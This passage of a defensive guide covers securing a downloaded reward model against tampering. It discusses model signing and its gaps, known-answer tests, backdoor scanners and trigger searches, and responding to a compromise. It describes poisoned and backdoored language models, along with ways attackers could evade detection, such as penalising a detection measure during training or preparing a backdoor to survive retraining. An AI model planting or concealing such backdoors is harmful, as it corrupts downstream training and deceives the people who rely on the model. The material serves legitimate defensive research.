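A signature on the manifest ties the files to Lab A but doesn't show how Lab A made them. CoSAI therefore distinguishes three kinds of signed claim: that a model has certain hashes, that a certain process and inputs produced it, and that it has some property, such as a test score. Its paper sets out three stages for adopting them, and OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) presented them to the public on 18 November 2025. For `rm-8b`, they could look like this:

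| Stage | What Lab A signs | What the second team can check |
|---|---|---|
| Basic integrity | the manifest | whether these are Lab A's files |
| Chaining and lineage | links to the chat model it started from | which earlier models `rm-8b` depends on |
| Structured attestations and policy | the preference data, training process and test results | whether the model meets the team's rules |

At the third stage, a program could automatically reject any reward model trained on a dataset that the team has banned.

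Google's 2023 proposal would record how a model was trained using SLSA provenance, an existing format for describing how software was built. It treats the training run as a build and the training data as one of the inputs. A hardened training platform would sign the record.

A provenance record comes closer than any other part of signing to addressing an original checkpoint that is itself bad, but it is still a claim, and an intruder on Lab A's training platform might be able to falsify it. Listing a dataset in the record also doesn't show that its labels were assigned honestly. In 2023, Google could recommend ready-made build services only for models that train without graphics processors, which ruled out a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters.

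The number of records is a practical obstacle. Maruseac says that a model with a long history could come with tens of separate files, so the project plans to put all claims into one file for version 2. An early proposal gave each signature its own line, but an attacker could then delete the line recording a failed safety test while the remaining signatures stayed valid.

A signature on a model's original weights doesn't cover a 4-bit copy, and someone who tampers with the weights during compression can validly sign the result. To connect the copy to the original, a user has to repeat the compression and compare hashes, which requires a record of the full build environment. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories with compressed GGUF models and found that none had such a record.

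They then tried to reproduce eight files from four of these repositories. They reproduced only one using just the information on the model cards. They reproduced seven on ordinary x86 processors after adding the exact number format of each block of weights and making sure that a compiler setting that affects rounding was right. The publishers had left out details that a checker needs to reproduce most of the files.

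### What a valid signature can miss

If Lab A trained `rm-8b` on poisoned preference data, it will sign the backdoored model in good faith and every signature check will succeed. Google (2025) states that signing protects users on the assumption that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

A thief who can log in as `release@lab-a.example` can sign an altered model, and the second team's verification command will report success. Signing still makes the attack harder, because a stolen upload token is no longer enough. Lab A should keep the login and the token separate, because this benefit is lost if one account or laptop gives access to both.

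Sigstore deals with identity theft mainly through its public log. Every use of Lab A's identity, even by a dishonest employee, leaves an entry that anyone can see. If Lab A finds an entry it can't explain, it can warn its users. Sigstore recommends that signers monitor the log and is developing a program to do so.

The log helps only after the theft, and only if someone is monitoring it. A team that downloads the altered model an hour after the theft may finish training before Lab A notices. Signatures made with bare keys or ordinary certificates don't appear in the log, so a thief can use a stolen private key without leaving a public trace.

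The log makes all of Lab A's signatures visible, but if Lab A has signed two versions, a dishonest hub can still send one team the first and another team the second. Google's claim that the log rules out showing different models to different users is therefore too strong.

A valid signature does not rule out an old or different model. If Lab A signed a version of `rm-8b` with a faulty chat template and later published a corrected one, a hub or mirror could keep delivering the faulty version, whose signature would still be valid. It could also deliver another of Lab A's signed models under the name `rm-8b`. This substitution could do great damage if, for a safety study, Lab A had trained a reward model to prefer harmful answers and signed it with the same identity.

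Kliukovkin therefore proposes checking the model's name and, where possible, its version in the signed statement, as well as the signer's identity. The proposal leaves open how to make sure that a version is recent enough. The second team can avoid both substitutions by also comparing the manifest hash with the one for the version it approved. For a new version, it needs the version number and hash from Lab A's announcement.

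An attacker who controls the storage can alter the model and delete `model.sig`. If the team's script skips verification when it finds no signature, it will load the altered model. Kliukovkin's design, which was still under review in July 2026, stops on any error, including a missing signature or a crashed verifier. Its warning-only mode is for gradual adoption and offers no protection. Strict checking lets an attacker block a training run by deleting the signature, but delaying a run does much less harm than corrupting the policy.

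While so few models are signed, a team can require signatures only from publishers known to sign. It can do this by recording each publisher's identity and login provider next to the model's name and pinned commit.

Verification depends on knowing whose signature to expect. An attacker can register a domain that resembles Lab A's, create an address there and sign with it. The team should therefore copy the expected address from Lab A's paper or website. If Lab A later changes its signing address, the next version will fail verification. The team should then confirm the new address with Lab A before editing the script, because an attacker would ask for the same edit.

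## Testing for altered scores and responding to a compromise

Matching hashes and a valid signature show that the second team has Lab A's files, but not what scores those files will produce on the team's own machines. A library update, a wrong setting or a layer that failed to load can change every score while the hashes still match. When Lab A publishes a new version, the hashes change whether the scores moved slightly or completely. The team can check for both problems by scoring conversations whose correct scores it already knows.

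### The known-answer test

The team picks about 200 conversations, scores them with the trusted version of `rm-8b` and stores the results. After every download, update or change of machine, it scores them again:

```python
import json, torch

for case in json.load(open("known_answers.json")):
    inputs = tokenizer.apply_chat_template(case["chat"], tokenize=True,
        return_dict=True, return_tensors="pt").to(model.device)
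    with torch.no_grad():
        score = model(**inputs).logits[0, 0].item()
    if not abs(score - case["score"]) <= 0.1:
        print(case["id"], "expected", case["score"], "got", score)
```

The 200 test conversations should resemble the team's training prompts and include both good and bad answers. The team should keep these conversations private, because an attacker who knows them can preserve their scores and change the scores of other conversations.

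| Change | What the test shows |
|---|---|
| The last layer's sign is reversed | every score changes sign |
| Another reward model has the same name | nearly all scores differ, with no clear pattern |
| The template lacks its closing marker | most scores shift |
| Two company names have swapped numbers in the tokenizer | only conversations that mention them differ |
| `std` in `config.json` has a minus sign | nothing, unless the test includes the framework's rescaling |
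| A trigger adds a bonus | nothing, unless a test conversation has the trigger and a favoured answer |

Because of changes like the one to `std`, the team should also run the test through its training framework and compare the rewards that reach the trainer.

A team without a trusted copy can test the model on pairs of answers where one is obviously better, such as a correct and an incorrect answer to a sum. A sound reward model should rank nearly all of 50 such pairs correctly, and a reversed one should get nearly all of them wrong. A model whose last layer has random weights would get about 25 right, with about a 1 in 84,000 chance of getting at least 40.

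### How much difference to allow

Identical files can give slightly different scores on different graphics processors or with different batch sizes, because either change can alter the order in which numbers are added. Computers round after each addition, so the order affects the result. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 1 twice still gives 256, while adding the two ones first gives 258. Graphics processors usually add in higher precision, which makes the errors much smaller, but the errors build up over dozens of layers.

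The right tolerance also depends on the size of the scores. Between 2 and 4, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.016 apart, so a tolerance of 0.1 allows a difference of about six steps. Between 16 and 32, they are 0.125 apart, so the same tolerance would reject a difference of even one step. A model with scores that high, such as Skywork's, needs a wider tolerance or a last layer that runs in 32 bits.

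The team can set its tolerance by running the trusted copy on every type of machine and with every batch size it uses, then allowing about twice the largest difference in scores. It should also check the average difference. If rounding moves each score randomly by about 0.05, the average over 200 conversations should move by only about 0.0035. An average shift of 0.02 would need an explanation, even if every individual score were within tolerance.

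### Why benchmark accuracy can't rule out a backdoor

Suppose the trusted version ranks 90% of a benchmark's 3,000 pairs correctly. The standard error of that figure is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 3,000) ≈ 0.0055,

or 0.55 percentage points. The backdoored reward model that Shi and colleagues trained for BadGPT lost only 0.25 points, less than half of that. The benchmark would need about 57,600 pairs for such a loss to equal two standard errors. Comparing two versions on the same pairs reduces the noise, but a drop of a quarter of a point could also come from honest retraining. Rando and Tramèr also warn that conventional evaluation has trouble detecting poisoned reward models.

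Random probing doesn't help much if the trigger is rare. If it affects one input in 100,000, the chance that 10,000 random inputs include at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%.

If tampering changes the score on one input in 100,000, a team must test about 300,000 random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing an altered score. The team also has to distinguish that score from the model's ordinary errors, and a reward model with 90% accuracy makes about 1,000 of those in 10,000 pairs.

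But a trigger that rare would seldom come up in training either, so the team should take its probes from its own training prompts. The table uses the 75,815 prompts of Amazon's Rufus-Air as an example:

| Share of prompts with the trigger | Prompts affected | Chance that a random 3,000 include one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,791 | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 76 | 95% |
| 0.01% | 8 | 26% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 3% |

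For each sampled prompt, the team has its policy write several answers and scores them with both the new version of the reward model and the trusted one. A bonus added by an attacker shows up only if at least one answer is of the kind the attacker favours, but without such answers the bonus can't affect training either.

### Comparing the weights with an earlier version

If the team has an earlier version of the checkpoint, it can subtract the old weights from the new ones to see how much each layer changed. Reversing the last layer alters one small block of weights. An edit with ROME, the algorithm behind PoisonGPT, usually alters one matrix in one layer. Retraining changes almost every layer a little, with or without a backdoor, so the team can't distinguish a legitimate update from a poisoned one by this comparison alone.

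Khilar (2026) tried to read the trigger itself from such a difference in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. The method measures how strongly the changes in a model's early layers act on each token in the vocabulary. The raw values are almost useless because all fine-tuned copies of a model tend to amplify the same directions. The token rankings from two clean copies had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's value with its usual range in a few clean copies and returns the token that stands out most. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

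The method's top candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. But an attacker who knew the method could add the method's measure to the training objective as a penalty. In every case, this defeated detection and the backdoor still worked.

Khilar tested no reward models and no models much larger than a billion parameters. The method might also work on `rm-8b`, because a reward model keeps the early layers of the chat model it started from. The second team would need that chat model and about five clean models fine-tuned from it.

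### A second reward model

A team without a trusted earlier version can score the same answers with a reward model from another source. The two models may use different scales, so the team compares which answer in each pair gets the higher score from each model. If both models are right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs. Two untampered models would therefore disagree on about 540 of 3,000 pairs, so the overall disagreement rate is weak evidence for or against a backdoor.

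The team should look for disagreements that cluster around a word or topic. If 40 of the pairs mention a certain bank, about seven disagreements would be normal, and 36 would be a strong reason to read those answers. Such a cluster is suspicious but doesn't prove tampering, because one of the two models may simply be weak on banking.

Some teams may want to use both models in training. In the earlier login-page example, the backdoored model scored secure code 2.1 and insecure code 3.6. Suppose a clean model on the same scale scores them 2.1 and −0.4. The averages are then 2.1 and 1.6, so secure code wins, but insecure code would win if the backdoor added a bonus above 5. Taking the lower of the two scores for each answer protects against a bonus of any size. An attacker who expects this can instead lower the backdoored model's score for secure code to −3, and insecure code then wins with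 −0.4.

The reward models' independence matters more than how the team combines their scores. Two models trained on the same poisoned preference data may share the backdoor, even if they come from different publishers. Rando and Tramèr used a clean reward model to measure how harmful their trained policies had become. This supports using one to measure harmfulness, but they didn't test whether it could detect a tampered reward model.

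### Backdoor scanners

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner for backdoored language models that needs no knowledge of the trigger. It uses the fact that these models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples. The scanner gives the model only the opening of its chat template and generates text under 510 different settings, which often makes the model reproduce such examples. It then searches the output for recurring strings and tests whether any of them changes the model's attention and answers in the way triggers do.

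The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed reply to their trigger and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using it as one of several defences and warns that it works best on fixed replies.

All of these were text-generating models. A reward model lacks the layer that predicts the next word, so it can't write out its training examples, and the scanner's first step doesn't work on `rm-8b`.

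Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) assembled about 800 backdoored language models with up to 70 billion parameters for *ToxScreen*. Three gradient-based search methods never found the planted trigger. Trying about 24,000 random tokens and ranking them by their effect identified it wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the trigger on the list, and a real defender couldn't be sure it was there.

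This kind of look-up would suit a reward model because each attempt needs only a score, not a judgement of a written answer. The second team could take candidate words from its own prompts, insert each into 150 pairs with a clear order, and count how often the order reverses. Testing 24,000 candidates would take 7.2 million scores, or 10 hours at 200 scores per second. The "SUDO" trigger would probably stand out, since it reversed so many pairs in Rando and Tramèr's models. A trigger made of two separate words might not, because 24,000 words form 576 million ordered combinations. Hughes and colleagues didn't try the look-up on reward models.

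*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) compares a suspect model's activations, the values it computes internally, with those of a second model trained to imitate them on ordinary prompts. The second model learns the normal behaviour but not the hidden one, so the two models diverge on prompts near the trigger. The suspects included two Llama-2 policies trained on poisoned feedback, and for both, the prompts with the largest differences were mostly relevant to the backdoor. Because the method doesn't require the suspect to write anything, it could suit reward models better than Microsoft's scanner does, but Haselhorst and colleagues tested it only on models that generate text.

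### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that some backdoors are beyond any practical test. They consider a customer who pays an untrusted company to train a classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change almost any input slightly so that the classifier gives the opposite answer. "Undetectable" means that no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. They prove this for two kinds of defender:

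| What the defender can do | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Query the model | any classifier | secure digital signatures exist |
| Read all the weights and training data | two types of network with one hidden layer and random features | certain lattice or statistical problems are hard |

In the first construction, part of the network checks the input for a signature and takes over only when it finds a valid one. Nobody can forge a signature without the key, so no set of test questions will find an input that triggers the takeover. Further training may not help either, since Goldwasser and colleagues also show that any network can be rebuilt so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

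The second result is about networks far simpler than an 8-billion-parameter transformer, so it doesn't show whether someone can hide a backdoor in `rm-8b` from a defender who reads the weights.

Despite both results, the second team can still tell that a file has changed if its hash differs from that of Lab A's original. The definition compares a backdoored model with what honest training might have produced, not with a particular original file. The theorem matters when there is no trusted original, or when Lab A itself is dishonest.

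A signature-based backdoor would also be poorly suited to corrupting a policy, because the policy can't produce valid signatures by trial and error and the team's prompts won't contain any unless the attacker supplies them. If a trigger is common enough to affect what the policy learns, the team may be able to find it in its prompts.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) offers a more hopeful result for defenders when attackers can only poison training labels, including RLHF preferences. If training on those labels teaches a model to recognise triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise them too. Few defenders have such examples before an incident. The proof also does not cover attackers who write the weights directly, as someone who replaces a checkpoint can.

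### The first hours after a discovery

Suppose the second team moved its pin in January, and Lab A announces in March that someone had altered that version of `rm-8b`.

The team first pauses every run that uses the model and blocks the bad version in its internal store. It also stops releasing policies from those runs. If the checkpoint may have run code, the team disconnects the affected machines from the network but leaves them on, because a restart erases evidence in memory.

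Next the team copies the reward model's files, the cache, the training logs and the policy checkpoints to storage that the training jobs can't reach, and records their hashes. It should also save the repository's commit history and file list, since the hub may take the repository down. Nobody should load the suspicious files to see what they do, except on an isolated machine.

The manifest hashes in the run records then show which runs used the altered files. The team also has to trace models derived from those runs, since a policy may have been the starting point for another one or generated its training data. If the team used the reward model to filter a dataset, it has to trace any model trained on that dataset too.

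If hostile code ran, or the team can't rule it out, the team has to revoke and replace every credential the job could read, such as hub tokens, cloud keys and database passwords, without waiting for the list of runs to be complete. It should do this from a clean machine, because code on an infected one could steal the new credentials too, and then reinstall the affected machines. If only numbers in safetensors files changed and remote code was off, replacing credentials is usually unnecessary.

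The team reports the problem to the hub and to Lab A, using the contact address on Lab A's website. Hugging Face has often acted within a day on malicious code. Altered scores are harder to demonstrate, so the report should include the commit hash, the expected and actual file hashes, and a few conversations with scores from the original and altered checkpoints. Another team with an older copy can then reproduce the result in minutes.

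### Which policies to retrain

Replacing the reward model stops further damage but doesn't change the policy's weights, which may still be fine. If the team saved the prompts and answers from a run, it can score them again with the good version, recalculate the normalized rewards, and compare them with the originals. If the tampering only added five points to every score, GRPO would have cancelled the change, and the policy needs no repair. If many normalized rewards differ, or the team didn't save the answers, it should assume that the policy learned something wrong.

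The obvious shortcut is to continue training with the good reward model. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) provide the most relevant recent evidence on this approach in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They gave coding agents a backdoor that uploaded a file of secrets whenever a certain comment appeared in the code, and it initially worked in 100% of tests. They then trained the agents on clean examples, followed by reinforcement learning with a reward for solving the task. In a second version, an attacker had prepared the backdoor to survive later training.

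| Parameters | Ordinary backdoor, after clean examples | After reinforcement learning | Prepared backdoor, after clean examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Training on clean examples removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning removed almost nothing more. Each figure comes from 100 tests, so differences of one or two percentage points are noise. Even a 7% success rate is dangerous if an attacker can try repeatedly, since 30 independent attempts would give an 89% chance of at least one success.

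An attacker who only replaces a reward model doesn't have the policy's weights, so couldn't prepare the backdoor as Zhan and colleagues did. The ordinary backdoor is the closer comparison, although it too came from training directly on poisoned examples, not from a reward model.

Results elsewhere vary with the type of trigger. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), where the trigger is input length, the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which backdoors with short triggers nearly disappeared after one round of safety training, while those with longer triggers survived several rounds.

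Specialised methods do better. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, installed a second backdoor, with a known trigger, in agents that already had an unknown one, then trained the agents to ignore the known trigger. Installing the second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. The original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 35 of the 40 runs that went on to this training. Internal traces of the old trigger could remain even when the agent behaved normally. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly judges that ordinary safety fine-tuning does not dependably clean a model, but that specialised removal can reduce the risk.

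A team that doesn't know the trigger can't measure whether any of this has worked on its own policy. It is safer to go back to the last policy checkpoint from before the first bad score and train again with a good reward model. If the run used the altered reward model from the start, that means starting over from the original chat model. The team therefore needs to keep a checkpoint from before each training stage and protect it from automatic cleanup.

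If retraining is too expensive and the team knows the trigger, it can train the policy to behave normally when the trigger is present. It should then also test incomplete and misspelled versions of the trigger, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often activate the backdoor. In their smallest model, a single token did so about half the time.
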